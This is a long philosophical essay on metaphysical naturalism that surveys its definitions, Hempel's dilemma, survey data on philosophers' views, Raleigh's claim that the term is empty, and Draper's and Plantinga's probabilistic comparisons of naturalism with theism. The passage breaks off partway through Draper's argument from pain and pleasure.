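# Metaphysical naturalism: a hypothesis, a definition or a worldview

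## What naturalism says and where the term comes from

Metaphysical naturalism is the view that everything that exists, or at least everything that has effects, is natural. Philosophers also call it ontological naturalism, since it concerns what exists. Naturalists reject gods, ghosts and other supernatural beings, meaning beings that act on the natural world without being part of it. The view matters most in the philosophy of religion, where its main rival is theism, and in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about. Its rivals in metaethics hold that goodness is a real property that no science could describe.

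Naturalists can disagree about what would prove naturalism wrong. W. V. Quine, probably the most influential American naturalist of the last century, accepted that sets exist because physics cannot do without mathematics. Hartry Field, also a naturalist, has argued that mathematics is a useful fiction and that there are no numbers. A convincing proof that numbers are real, timeless objects would not have undermined Quine's naturalism, but other naturalists would have to count it as a defeat. Naturalists are divided in the same way over moral facts and over the possibility that conscious experience is something more than the workings of the brain.

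Part of the trouble is the phrase "or at least" in the definition. Timeless numbers count against naturalism if it covers everything real, but not if it covers only causes, because numbers cause nothing. The other part is that philosophers disagree about what sort of thing naturalism is, and so about whether evidence is relevant to it.

### Neighbouring views

The term "methodological naturalism" refers to two quite different doctrines. In philosophy, it is the view that philosophy and science pursue the same kind of knowledge by the same kind of method. The British philosopher David Papineau, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), takes it to mean that philosophers, like scientists, try to learn substantive truths about the natural world and must answer to observation. On this view, philosophers differ from scientists mainly in asking more general questions, about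 causation or time, for example, rather than viruses or stars.

A person can accept metaphysical naturalism without this view of philosophy. Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, argued in the 1990s that the physical facts determine all other facts, yet he began his inquiries by analysing everyday concepts such as free will or moral value, and only then asked what in the physical world corresponds to them. Conversely, a theist might treat the existence of God as one more explanatory theory, to be judged by observation, and conclude that it is true.

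Methodological naturalism is the rule that scientists should not appeal to the supernatural in their explanations. A devout geologist who dates rocks as her atheist colleagues do follows this rule but rejects metaphysical naturalism. Papineau describes a closely related view, that natural science requires no particular attitude to religion. He notes that it interests philosophers of religion because many of them want to show that believers can practise science just as unbelievers do without giving up their faith. The religious philosopher Alvin Plantinga, by contrast, holds that religious doctrines do make a difference to how people should practise science.

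Physicalism, the view that everything is physical or wholly constituted by the physical, is stronger than metaphysical naturalism. In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, David Chalmers argued that experience is not physical but arises from physical processes according to fixed laws of nature, a position he called naturalistic dualism. Similarly, after physicists accepted the conservation of energy in the middle of the nineteenth century, many people went on believing in special mental and vital forces but came to think that strict laws governed them. Papineau counts this earlier view as a kind of naturalism that falls short of physicalism.

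Atheism is a weaker claim than naturalism. Naturalists deny that there is a God who acts on the world from outside it, but someone might deny that any god exists and still believe in karma or telepathy. In his essay *Naturalism*, the philosopher of religion Graham Oppy includes both in a long list of things that naturalists reject.

### The history of the term

The present use of "naturalism" comes from debates in the United States in the first half of the twentieth century. In *Evolutionary Naturalism* (1922), Roy Wood Sellars of the University of Michigan remarked that everyone had become a naturalist. He complained, as one still could, that the shared creed was so vague that it marked a direction of thought more than a definite belief.

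The best-known members of the movement were John Dewey, the leading pragmatist of the day, and two younger philosophers in New York, Ernest Nagel and Sidney Hook. They wanted to bring philosophy closer to science, and held that nature is all there is and that the scientific method should be applied to every subject, including what they called the human spirit. A collection of essays by them and their allies, *Naturalism and the Human Spirit*, came out in 1944. From early on, then, "naturalism" covered both a thesis about what exists and a thesis about method. People already disagreed about whether the first thesis committed them to materialism. In 1945 Dewey, Hook and Nagel replied to a critic with a joint article, "Are Naturalists Materialists?" They agreed that minds depend on bodies but did not accept that talk of minds reduces to talk of matter.

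Quine moved the emphasis to method. In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969) he proposed that the study of knowledge should become a part of psychology, and he denied that philosophers can justify science from a standpoint outside it. He held that we should decide what exists by looking to our best scientific theory as a whole, and he accepted sets on that basis.

Papineau begins his survey of naturalism by conceding that the term has "no very precise meaning" in contemporary philosophy. His explanation is partly sociological. Most philosophers regard "naturalist" as a compliment, and few are happy to call themselves non-naturalists. Those with weaker naturalist commitments therefore define the word loosely so that they still qualify, while those with stronger commitments define it more strictly. If he is right, definitions of naturalism are seldom neutral, and it is worth asking which philosophers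 each one counts as naturalists.

### How many philosophers are naturalists

In November 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers' opinions through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. Oppy reports its results. Of 3226 respondents, 1803 were faculty members or held doctorates and 829 were graduate students. Overall, 73% called themselves atheists and 50% naturalists. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 72% were theists and only 20% naturalists, while among everyone else 79% were atheists and 58% naturalists.

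These percentages do not all describe the same people. The overall figures are for the smaller group that Bourget and Chalmers (2014) focused on in *What do philosophers believe?*, 931 faculty members at 99 leading departments. Nearly all of these departments are in English-speaking countries, and most are strong in analytic philosophy. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* lists 464 naturalists and 678 atheists in that group. Only 47 of the 931 listed philosophy of religion among their specialisms. If 79% of the other 884 had been atheists, there would have been about 698 atheists among them, more than the 678 in the whole group. The split by specialism must therefore come from a wider pool or a different way of counting.

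Within the group of 931, Bourget and Chalmers found that specialising in the philosophy of religion correlated with theism (0.35, where 0 is no connection and 1 a perfect one) and, less strongly, with non-naturalism (0.19). Studying the arguments may lead people to theism, or theists may be more likely to choose to study them, and the survey cannot separate the two.

A second survey, in 2020, covered a much broader population from around the world. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show 50.2% for naturalism and 31.1% for non-naturalism. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2009, because they leave out 236 people who skipped the question or felt unfamiliar with it, whereas the 2009 percentages include such people among the "other" answers. Including them lowers naturalism to about 43.5%. The organisers also compared similar departments across the two years and found that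 more philosophers declined to choose in 2020, while naturalism fell from 49.8% to 43.2% and non-naturalism from 25.9% to 22.7%.

It is hard to know what the respondents meant by their answers. The question was "Metaphilosophy: naturalism or non-naturalism?", with neither term defined. "Metaphilosophy" means the study of philosophy's own nature and methods, so a careful respondent could have taken the question to be only about method. Bourget and Chalmers knew that many of their labels were ambiguous, but kept them short because they thought longer descriptions would introduce new ambiguities.

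The counts show some of the confusion. There were 678 atheists, 526 physicalists about the mind and 464 naturalists, so at least 214 atheists and at least 62 physicalists did not choose naturalism. Some of them may believe that the mind is physical but that numbers are real and non-natural, and others probably took naturalism to be a method. Naturalists tended to deny that abstract objects such as numbers exist, but the correlation was only 0.32, so many of them may accept such objects.

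Papineau thinks that the great majority of contemporary philosophers would accept naturalism in the mild sense of the 1940s, which rejects supernatural beings and gives science a role in understanding human life. But only half of those surveyed accepted the label. Nearly three quarters were atheists, which is much closer to the majority he describes, and my guess is that many respondents understood "naturalism" as something more demanding.

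### Four readings and five test cases

Philosophers who argue over whether naturalism is true often mean different kinds of thing by it. Some treat it as a hypothesis about how the world is, which evidence can support or count against, as it can with theism. Others use "natural" so broadly that naturalism becomes true by definition. Hempel's dilemma illustrates this danger. If "natural" is defined by today's science, naturalism is probably false, and if it is defined by a finished science, naturalism is trivial. A third group treats naturalism as a stance, meaning an attitude or policy of inquiry. Michael Rea, for example, describes it as a research programme, a set of dispositions to trust some sources of evidence and not others, which cannot be true or false. Still others treat it as a worldview to be compared as a whole with rival worldviews. Oppy does this, though the metaphysical claim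 at the core of his version is only that all causes are natural.

People know something a priori if their justification does not depend on experience, for example that no bachelor is married, and a posteriori if it does, for example the boiling point of water. If naturalism were true by definition, it would be a priori. Oppy holds that his naturalism is a posteriori. On his view, logic and the meanings of words do not rule out ghosts or telepathy, so we have to look at the world to find good reason to reject them.

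The likelihood of evidence on a given hypothesis is how probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true. Suppose an old house creaks at night. Creaking is perhaps 90% probable if a ghost haunts the house, and also 90% probable if the house has loose floorboards and no ghost. The two likelihoods are equal, so the creaking gives no reason to prefer the ghost. The probability that there is a ghost is a different figure, which also depends on how plausible ghosts were before anyone heard the creaking.

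Five cases help to compare definitions of naturalism. Ghosts are the easiest, since a ghost that slams doors is a cause from outside the natural world, though a ghost that physicists could measure and predict would be harder to classify. God, as theists usually conceive of God, made the natural world and can act on it. Unlike ghosts, God has many able defenders among philosophers. Irreducible consciousness is experience that the physical facts do not determine, so that a creature could match a human being atom for atom and feel nothing. Numbers, if they exist, seem to be outside space and time and to have no effects on anything. Non-natural moral facts are those that G. E. Moore defended in 1903, when he argued that a complete natural description of a situation always leaves open whether the situation is good.

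Naturalism about causes alone excludes God and ghosts that slam doors, but allows numbers and moral facts that have no effects. Naturalism about all of reality also excludes numbers and, arguably, those moral facts. Consciousness is harder to classify. If it is non-physical and moves our bodies, a physicalist has to reject it, but someone like Chalmers can still call it natural as long as it obeys laws. Their disagreement is then about the word "natural" itself.

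## What "natural" means, and when naturalism becomes true by definition

Defining the supernatural as what acts on the natural world from outside does not explain what "natural" means, because the definition already uses the word. Philosophers have proposed several independent definitions, most of which rest on one of five ideas. A thing might be natural because current science recognises it, because a finished science would recognise it, because it exists in space and time, because it has causal powers, or because it is not fundamentally mental.

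We can test these ideas by supposing that each of the five test cases is real and asking whether it would then be natural. Nearly all naturalists want the answer to be no for ghosts and God, but whichever answer we give for each of the other three, some naturalists will dislike it.

### Five definitions and their verdicts

If "natural" means "recognised by current science", ghosts and God are not natural. Nor is irreducible consciousness, since psychologists and neuroscientists study experience without treating it as a basic ingredient of the world. Numbers are natural if Quine was right that physics cannot do without them, but not if Field is right that they are useful fictions. This definition also excludes many ordinary things. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell introduced new fundamental laws of electromagnetism, after others had repeatedly failed to explain electricity and magnetism mechanically.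 By this definition the electromagnetic field was not natural in 1850, and any particle that physicists have yet to discover is not natural now.

Defining "natural" by a finished science removes that problem, but then nobody can give a verdict until the science is finished. By this definition, ghosts would be natural if scientists established that they exist and worked out how they behave. In *What is Physicalism?*, Colin McGinn imagines a physicist who devises a successful theory of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, which physics then absorbs as it once absorbed electromagnetism. He asks whether this would show that the mind is physical. If "physical" just means "found in finished physics", it would, even though the new theory treats experience as basic, which physicalists deny.

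Defining "natural" as existing in space and time wrongly counts ghosts as natural, since a ghost that haunts a house is in a particular place at a particular time. The definition excludes God, on the usual view of God, and it also excludes numbers. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Papineau instead takes the central thought of ontological naturalism to be that everything in space and time is physical or physically constituted. Space and time then determine which things the claim is about, and "physical" still needs a definition.

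A more elaborate version treats the natural world as a single domain, connected in space and causally complete. Thomas Raleigh (2024), in *The Emptiness of Naturalism*, points out that ghosts, angels and souls are usually thought to interact with physical things, so they would belong to the same domain as everything else. David Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as concrete as ours but have no spatial or causal links to it. Papineau thinks that this version of naturalism rules them out. Raleigh replies that the same test would presumably count against the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, which some physicists accept.

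The idea that to be real is to have causal powers is called the Eleatic principle, after the speaker from Elea who proposes it in Plato's *Sophist*. As a definition of "natural", it has strange results. Ghosts that slam doors would be natural, and so would God, if God exists, since God would have more causal power than anything else. Numbers and Moore's moral facts would not be natural, because they have no effects. Consciousness would be natural if it moves our bodies, but not if epiphenomenalists are right that experience has no effects. Oppy's claim that all causes are natural would also become empty, since it would mean only that all causes have causal powers. Naturalists who restrict their claim to causes therefore need some other account of "natural".

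The last definition is negative. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, defend the proposal that "physical" should mean "not mental", an approach called the via negativa, or negative way. By "not mental" they mean "not mental in a basic, irreducible way". Otherwise someone who believed that thoughts are brain processes would have to say that thoughts are not mental. Raleigh notes that philosophers can define "natural" in the same way. Irreducible consciousness is then non-natural, and so are ghosts and God, if they are minds that do not consist of anything mindless. Numbers are natural, because a number is not a mind. An impersonal karma that repaid good and bad deeds without any mind would also be natural, although karma is on Oppy's list of things that naturalists reject.

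The table shows whether each test case would be natural under each definition, if it were real.

| "Natural" means | Ghosts | God | Irreducible consciousness | Numbers | Non-natural moral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised by current science | No | No | No | Yes, if Quine is right | No |
| Recognised by finished science | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if Quine is right | Unknown |
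| In space and time | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Having causal powers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has effects | No | No |
| Not fundamentally mental | No | No | No | Yes | Disputed |

Only two of these definitions of "natural" exclude both ghosts and God. One counts as natural only what current science recognizes, and the other only what involves nothing mental at the fundamental level. The first also excludes everything that scientists have yet to discover.

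### Hempel's dilemma

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel raised this problem for physicalism in the 1960s and returned to it in 1980. Tim Crane and D. H. Mellor pressed it in "There Is No Question of Physicalism" (1990), where they concluded that no available notion of the physical is good enough to make physicalism a serious question.

The problem arose because physicalists deferred to physics, a shift that Jessica Wilson (2005) describes in *On Characterizing the Physical*. Earlier materialists listed features that all matter was supposed to have, such as taking up space, being impenetrable and interacting only deterministically. Physicists then found that subatomic particles have few if any of these features. Materialists stopped trying to say in advance what matter is like and left the question to physics, so they had to say which physics they meant.

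Applied to naturalism, the argument runs as follows:

1. Naturalists who define "natural" by science must mean either current science or finished science.
2. Past science was incomplete and partly wrong, and current science very probably is too.
3. So if "natural" means "recognised by current science", some real things are very probably not natural, and naturalism is very probably false.
4. Nobody knows what finished science will recognise, except that a complete and correct account of everything will leave out nothing real.
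5. So if "natural" means "recognised by finished science", naturalism either has no content that anyone can now assess or is true by definition.
6. So a naturalism defined by science is very probably false, or else it is indeterminate or trivial.

Premise 5 combines two complaints about physicalism, that its content is indeterminate and that it is trivial. Wilson notes that Hempel himself meant the first, while Noam Chomsky and others pressed the second. She thinks neither does much damage to physicalism. Physics aims to describe the most basic things we need to explain the rest. Even if physicists never mention money or marriage, someone can still ask whether these are anything over and above what physics describes, and the answer could be yes or no. Physicalism would therefore not be true by definition.

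That reply works less well for naturalism. Naturalists who appeal to "science" usually mean more than physics, and the sciences together already study money, marriage and minds. Because they leave out less than physics alone does, premise 4 is more plausible for naturalism than it was for physicalism.

### Keeping to current science

Andrew Melnyk accepted premise 3 in 1997 but denied that physicalists need to worry about it. He compared their attitude to physicalism with scientists' attitude to a theory they favour. Scientists, he argued, need only think the theory more probable than its relevant rivals. A relevant rival must be meant to explain much of what the theory is meant to explain, and someone must have formulated it. "Physicalism is false" explains nothing, so it is not a relevant rival.

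Suppose physicalism has a probability of 10%, dualism 4% and idealism 1%, and the remaining 85% belongs to theories nobody has thought of yet. Physicalism is then very probably false, but it is still more probable than the other known views. Melnyk thinks believing this is enough to make someone a physicalist.

Wilson objects that current physics has no chance of being true, because it combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity, and the two are inconsistent. A theory with zero probability cannot be more probable than its rivals. She thinks scientists really believe that their theories are on the right track. But she doubts that anyone can explain what "closer to the truth" means for fundamental physics without referring to a better, future physics, which brings back the problem of finished science.

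I don't think the inconsistency defeats the definition. Melnyk's physicalism is a claim about what everything consists of, and two theories with incompatible laws can both be right that there are electrons. The greater difficulty is that the definition depends on the physics of one date. Daniel Stoljar imagines a world that contains only the solid atoms of Democritus and suggests that physicalism would be true there, but on Melnyk's definition it would be false. Melnyk accepts the similar consequence that the seventeenth-century materialist Thomas Hobbes was not a physicalist, though he says that Hobbes's view and physicalism have a good deal in common. People called themselves naturalists before the neutron was discovered, and it would be odd if their doctrine had changed with each change in physics.

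### Describing finished science in advance

Other philosophers try to say enough about finished science to give naturalism some content now. Rea uses the dilemma as part of his case for treating naturalism as a research programme. A reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks he makes the choice too stark, and suggests tying "natural" loosely to current science, which would make naturalism vague but still substantive. Naturalists could also start from agreed examples of the supernatural, such as God, angels and fairies, and rely on people's broad agreement about new cases. This is probably how most people use the word. But it does not help with consciousness, numbers or moral facts, because people do not broadly agree about them.

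The remaining suggestion, from Jeffrey Poland, is to identify physics by its questions. He takes physics to be the science that accounts for space-time and for the composition and interactions of whatever occupies it. Wilson replies that this brings back the danger of triviality, because anything at all might turn out to occupy space-time. Wilson also reports Janice Dowell's objection that Poland would have to accept occupants with miraculous powers.

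On Dowell's own account, a physical theory must also fit its subject matter into a unified pattern of laws that people can use to explain and predict events. A being whose acts no law could capture would not be physical, and its existence would make physicalism false. So physicalism is neither trivial nor indeterminate. But Dowell accepts that if quarks turned out to be conscious in a regular, predictable way, their consciousness would be physical. She suggests that this possibility is incredible, but that we are mistaken in thinking the meaning of "physical" rules it out.

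If obeying laws were enough to make something natural, Chalmers would be right to call his dualism naturalistic, because he thinks that experience obeys laws. A ghost would also be natural if its behavior followed laws.

### The via negativa

Wilson agrees with Dowell that finished physics has some definite content, but worries that it might include things no physicalist should accept, such as conscious particles. She therefore counts something as physical if current or future physics describes it at least approximately accurately and it is not fundamentally mental. She argues that philosophers need a concept of the physical mainly to discuss how minds fit into the world, which they cannot do if a basic mind might count as physical. She does not claim that the meaning of the word "physical" alone settles the matter.

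Montero and Papineau drop the reference to physics, so for them the dilemma does not arise in its original form. Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer objected in 2001 that it still applies to the evidence. Papineau and David Spurrett had argued that physiologists have looked for special mental causes in the body and found none. Gillett and Witmer asked whether this meant current physiology, which does not explain every bodily movement, or a future physiology, which might include minds.

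Montero and Papineau reply that they never claimed that physiology explains everything. They claim only that physiologists have looked hard for irreducible mental causes and failed to find them. Current physiology is enough to support their inference that there probably are none. They admit that failing to find something is sometimes weak evidence, as when someone visits a cellar only in the daytime and concludes that it has no bats. But they add that no other kind of empirical investigation has found such causes either.

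Robert Bishop, in *The Via Negativa* (2010), argues that this inductive support begs the question in favour of physicalism. That would be a serious fault if physiologists had decided beforehand to call whatever they found non-mental, but less serious if a mental force would have shown up as a movement that the known forces could not explain. Raphaël Fiorese (2016) defends a version of the via negativa against Stoljar, who doubts that any definition of "physical" can make physicalism both possibly true and worthy of its name.

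Montero herself has asked elsewhere why the via negativa should exclude only minds. If moral or aesthetic forces turned out to act on particles, physicalism would surely be in trouble, but excluding each one separately would look arbitrary. Wilson answers that moral agents and aesthetic responses depend on minds, so excluding basic minds excludes them too. This is plausible for agents and responses, but less so for moral facts as Moore understood them. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one filthy, and thought the beautiful one would still be better. If he was right, goodness does not always depend on a mind, so the via negativa does not exclude it.

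### Stroud on naturalism and open-mindedness

The Canadian philosopher Barry Stroud noticed that naturalists tend to respond to hard cases by widening their idea of nature. In "The Charm of Naturalism" (1996), he compared naturalism to world peace, in that almost everyone "swears allegiance to it" but people disagree about what they may do in its name (reprinted in *Barry Stroud on Defining Naturalism*).

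Mathematics shows why naturalists come under pressure to widen what they count as natural. Human beings are part of nature, and it is hard to make sense of their counting and calculating without accepting that seven plus five is twelve. So naturalists have to accept some mathematical truths, and they must either admit that they accept things beyond nature or say that nature includes whatever makes those truths true. Stroud asked naturalists who exclude mathematics from nature what difference the exclusion makes. Naturalists who include it have another problem, because they can then include colours, values and anything else their explanations require.

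The result is a rule that we should accept whatever we must accept to make sense of the world. Stroud said that we could "drop the term 'naturalism'" and call this open-mindedness. The rule does not distinguish naturalists from their opponents. A theist who thinks that we cannot make sense of the world without God follows it as faithfully as Quine did when he accepted sets.

Stroud thought that the slogan still appealed to people who agree that there are no supernatural agents. This belief is more definite than open-mindedness. Naturalists who widen the idea of nature to include numbers, colours and values, but would give up the label if there were a God, need to explain why they stop there.

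Some philosophers of religion extend naturalism to include religious views. Bishop and Perszyk (2025), in *Religious Naturalism*, describe an ultimate reality that supports moral ideals and the hope of human fulfilment. They suggest that such an account can be "expansively" naturalist, because it takes the natural world to be the only concrete reality and goes beyond well-confirmed science without contradicting it. Their account counts as naturalism if the term excludes only a second concrete world.

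### Raleigh's argument that the word is empty

Raleigh, whose paper was joint winner of the journal *Philosophy*'s 2023 essay prize, goes further than Hempel or Stroud. He thinks it makes no difference whether we call something natural, even in the supposedly clear cases.

Suppose researchers establish beyond reasonable doubt that ghosts exist and sometimes affect things detectably. Theorist A says nature has turned out to contain ghosts as well as planets, animals and atoms. Theorist B says reality has two parts, nature and a supernatural realm that contains the ghosts. A and B can agree about everything that ghosts are and do. They disagree only about whether to use "nature" for the whole of reality or for part of it, and Raleigh calls this an empty verbal dispute.

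He allows that A and B might also have a real disagreement. A might think that ghosts consist of familiar particles and forces, and B that they are a fundamentally new kind of thing. But he does not think this disagreement would be about naturalism. Maxwell also added something fundamental to physics, and nobody thinks this made electromagnetism supernatural.

False theories raise the same problem. Some believers in telepathy run experiments, calculate statistical significance and publish the results in journals. Raleigh sees no point in asking whether their theory is a false naturalistic one or a false supernatural one. He thinks it is false in the same way as claims to have achieved cold fusion, and differs only in how implausible we find it. Similarly, Plantinga holds that God is outside nature, while theists such as Fiona Ellis and Arthur Peacocke hold that God is part of it. Raleigh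 thinks that if we knew that God made the world and will judge us after death, we would learn nothing more by settling which side was right.

Chalmers calls his view naturalistic dualism. He proposes to add experience and its laws to our picture of nature, and he compares this to Maxwell's addition of electromagnetism. Someone who followed the via negativa would say that the view is not naturalistic. But Raleigh argues that if Chalmers had called it non-naturalistic dualism, he would still have been claiming that experience is basic and follows its own laws, and the arguments for and against the view would have been the same.

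*The Emptiness of Naturalism* uses Quine as an example when discussing numbers. Quine accepted sets, and he sometimes toyed with the idea that physical objects reduce to numbers, and numbers to sets. It is unclear whether he ever endorsed this. If he did, he believed that everything is ultimately abstract, even though many regard him as the model naturalist.

Joshua Harris (2025), in *Is Naturalism Ideology?*, accepts and builds on Raleigh's argument. He argues that naturalism is an ideology in Marx's sense, a dominant set of ideas that makes a historical accident look inevitable and the interests of one group look like everyone's. Part of his evidence is Peter Harrison's history of the idea. Victorian writers such as Thomas Henry Huxley described an age-old contest between naturalism and supernaturalism, though the early Greek philosophers did not draw that distinction. John Cottingham (2024),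 in *Which naturalism?*, also finds that "nature" and "natural" no longer mean what they once did.

However, a recent distinction can still be clear. Harris also objects that naturalists deny what matters most to people, and he quotes Alex Rosenberg's view that there is no God and the universe has no purpose. These are definite claims, and Harris could not object to them if the naturalism he has in mind were empty.

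### What survives without the word

Raleigh wants philosophers to keep the arguments in which they now use "naturalism", but to ask, of any disputed thing, whether we have to accept it as a basic feature of reality or can explain it by things we already accept. If it is basic, we should ask whether it has any effects of its own. If it does, we ought to be able to detect them, and if it has none, someone has to explain how we could know about it. Philosophers can ask these questions about consciousness, free will and numbers without using the word "natural".

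The dispute about whether minds came first can also be stated without the word "natural". Theists believe in a mind that does not depend on anything mindless and on which everything else depends. Most of their opponents believe that every mind depends on things that are not minds, such as cells. Both views are clear enough to be true or false. Raleigh concedes that we could stipulate a meaning of this sort for "naturalism", but says that we would gain little because we can state the thesis without the label.

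He is right about the label, but "empty" is too strong for what he has shown. Biologists who know everything about how viruses work can still disagree about whether viruses are alive. Their disagreement may well be verbal, but that does not make "there is no life on Mars" an empty claim. The disagreement between A and B is verbal because they already agree on everything else about ghosts. Before the discovery, someone who said that all minds depend on mindless things was making a claim that the existence of ghosts might have refuted.

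Raleigh's advice to take each case separately also leaves out a connection that naturalists often see between the cases. People once attributed thunder and disease to minds and later found mindless causes, and naturalists take this as a reason to expect mindless causes in other cases. Their inference may be weak, but they need a general claim to make it.

The general claim can take two forms. The first is that there are no basic agents, meaning beings that think and act without depending on anything mindless. Ghosts and God, as most people conceive them, are basic agents, but Chalmers's laws of experience are not. The second is that there is no basic experience of any kind, which physicalists accept and Chalmers denies. Chalmers and the physicalists can therefore agree on the first claim while disputing the second, without arguing about what "natural" means.

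Neither claim settles whether numbers exist or whether goodness is a property that no science could describe, since someone can believe in numbers and in such a property and still consistently deny that any mind is basic. Moral philosophers who call goodness natural usually mean something else, for instance that people can discover what is good by observation.

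## Naturalism as a hypothesis that competes with theism

Philosophers of religion argue more than anyone else about whether any mind is basic, and many of them treat naturalism as a hypothesis to weigh against theism. Plantinga and Paul Draper, a critic of theism at Purdue University, both do this but define naturalism differently.

### Plantinga's definition and Draper's

Plantinga, in *Evolution vs. Naturalism*, defines naturalism as the idea that there is no such person as God or anything like God. The words "anything like God" make naturalism stronger than atheism. Plantinga says that Aristotle, the Stoics and Hegel could have called themselves atheists but not naturalists. Aristotle believed in a Prime Mover that accounts for all change, the Stoics in a divine reason at work throughout the world, and Hegel in an all-embracing spirit he called the Absolute.

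Plantinga concedes that this is a bit vague. In Internet Infidels' *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (2007), his opening statement in an online debate with Draper, he asks how much like God a thing must be before someone who believes in it no longer counts as a naturalist, but he doesn't answer. A ghost is a mind without a body, as God is, but it is not wise or powerful and it created nothing, so a world with ghosts and no God might still count as naturalistic by his test. Plantinga says someone who believes in Plato's Idea of the Good is not a naturalist. It is harder to say whether the same is true of someone who believes in Moore's goodness, because Plato's Good helps to explain why other things exist and Moore's does not.

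The definition does not mention consciousness, but Plantinga says that nearly all naturalists are materialists about human beings, and for the purposes of his argument he counts materialism as part of naturalism. Thomas Nagel, reviewing a later book of Plantinga's in The New York Review of Books, says that Plantinga's naturalism also includes the claim that the world describable by natural science is all there is. A person could easily accept the original definition and reject both additions.

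Draper (2007), in *In Defense of Sensible Naturalism*, accepts that naturalism rules out supernatural beings but objects to equating it with materialism. He thinks that being in pain is a mental feature that only the person in pain can know by feeling it, and that no description of neurons captures it. He sees no reason for naturalists to deny this, provided they hold that such features depend causally on how matter is organised. He calls naturalism "sensible" if it accepts irreducible mental features and accepts that they can affect behaviour, and "extreme" if it denies either claim.

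Plantinga replied that he and Draper meant different things by "materialism". He had meant that people have no immaterial soul, which leaves open whether their mental properties reduce to physical ones. He thought Draper's sensible naturalism was very close to a common kind of materialism. That part of their dispute was mostly about a word, but they still disagreed about whether such a naturalist can trust her own mind. Plantinga's argument about cognitive reliability was meant to show that she cannot.

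In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017), Draper defines two opposed hypotheses about where things came from, without using the word "natural" in either definition. Source physicalism is the claim that the physical world existed before the mental world and caused it to exist. Source idealism is the claim that the mental world came first and caused the physical one. Neither is a claim about what minds are made of. A source physicalist can believe that experience is something in addition to the brain, as long as experience would not have existed without earlier physical things.

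Source physicalism rules out God as theists usually conceive of God, since that God existed before matter and made it. It allows irreducible consciousness that arises from brains, and it implies nothing about numbers or Moore's moral facts, which are neither minds nor physical things. It also allows most ghosts in stories, because they are the ghosts of people who once had bodies, so their minds began with a physical cause. Draper notes that source physicalism is arguably compatible with a God who emerged from the physical world.

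Source physicalism and source idealism do not cover every possibility. If the simplest particles have always had some faint experience, as some philosophers now suggest, neither the mental nor the physical came first. Draper wants to compare two definite hypotheses, so they do not need to be the only ones.

### Why Draper does not compare theism with its denial

Draper thinks it is too hard to tell whether the evidence favours theism or atheism, because atheism is only the claim that theism is false. If "God" means an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect creator, atheism is true whether the physical world came first, an impersonal Absolute produced everything, or a cruel or indifferent being did. These hypotheses lead us to expect very different worlds.

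The probability of some evidence E if theism (T) is false is therefore an average over all these alternatives, H1, H2 and so on, with each weighted by how probable it is if theism is false:

P(E | not T) = P(E | H1) × P(H1 | not T) + P(E | H2) × P(H2 | not T) + …

Nobody can list every alternative, let alone weight them. Draper calls the task prohibitively difficult and says that no one has attempted it.

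Vague design hypotheses face the same difficulty. Physicists have found that several constants of nature, such as the strengths of the forces, seem to lie within the narrow ranges that allow life, and some theists argue that a designer set them. Robin Collins, who defends this fine-tuning argument in Internet Infidels' *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design*, agrees with Draper that fine-tuning gives us no reason to believe in a designer whose motives we know nothing about, since such a designer might have wanted a universe of empty space. Collins therefore compares theism, which attributes motives to the designer, with the hypothesis that there is a single universe and no designer.

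Comparing two specific hypotheses shows how many times more probable one is than the other, but not how probable either is. This can still be enough to reject one of them. Suppose source physicalism is nine times as probable as theism. They cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the probability of theism is at most 0.1. Source physicalism might also be improbable, if some third hypothesis is more probable than both. This result is enough for Draper, who aims to show that theism is very probably false, not that naturalism is true. Likewise, if a theist showed that theism was nine times as probable as source physicalism, source physicalism would be improbable, but the theist would not have shown that God exists.

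### Prior probability and likelihood

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for these comparisons. If N is a naturalistic hypothesis and T is theism, then

P(N | E) / P(T | E) = [P(N) / P(T)] × [P(E | N) / P(E | T)]

The ratio on the left is how many times more probable N is than T given the evidence E. It equals the ratio of their prior probabilities (how probable they were before we considered E) multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. A hypothesis can end up more probable because its prior probability was higher or because it fits the evidence better.

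The prior probabilities are more controversial. Draper argues that source physicalism and source idealism are equally probable before any evidence, because they are equally specific and each is the mirror image of the other. Traditional theism is a version of source idealism which adds that a single mind made the world and that this mind is eternal, morally perfect, and unlimited in power and knowledge. Each of these added claims could be false, so Draper concludes that theism is many times less probable than source idealism, and therefore than source physicalism.

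Theism entails source idealism, so it cannot be more probable than source idealism. How much less probable it is depends on how well the claims it adds fit together. Richard Swinburne, the best-known defender of a probabilistic case for God, holds that simplicity also affects prior probability and that a being of unlimited power is simpler than one whose power stops at some particular point. If he is right, adding unlimited power, knowledge and goodness may lower theism's probability much less than Draper thinks, though theism could still be wrong that the mind behind the world is of this simplest kind.

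The claim that the two source hypotheses have equal prior probabilities can also be challenged. Draper relies on Hume's view that only observation can tell us what causes what, so we cannot tell from the ideas of matter and mind alone which could produce the other. Someone who thinks reflection shows that matter could never produce experience will reject this view and give source physicalism a much lower prior probability, so for them consciousness will count against naturalism before they weigh any evidence.

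### The argument from pain and pleasure

Draper's best-known argument relies on likelihoods. It appeared in his 1989 paper "Pain and Pleasure: An Evidential Problem for Theists" and develops an idea of Hume's. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the character Philo observes that living things are enormously varied, destroy one another and fail to find happiness. He concludes that whatever produced them probably does not care whether they fare well or badly.

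Draper turned this into the hypothesis of indifference. It states that neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on earth results from benevolent or malevolent actions by non-human persons. His evidence is everything we have observed, or learned from other people, about when humans and animals feel pain and pleasure. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The parts and processes of living things, such as hearts, claws and digestion, generally contribute to survival and reproduction.
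2. If the hypothesis of indifference is true, we have no reason to expect pain and pleasure to be different. We should expect them to serve survival and reproduction too, with some useless pain as a by-product.
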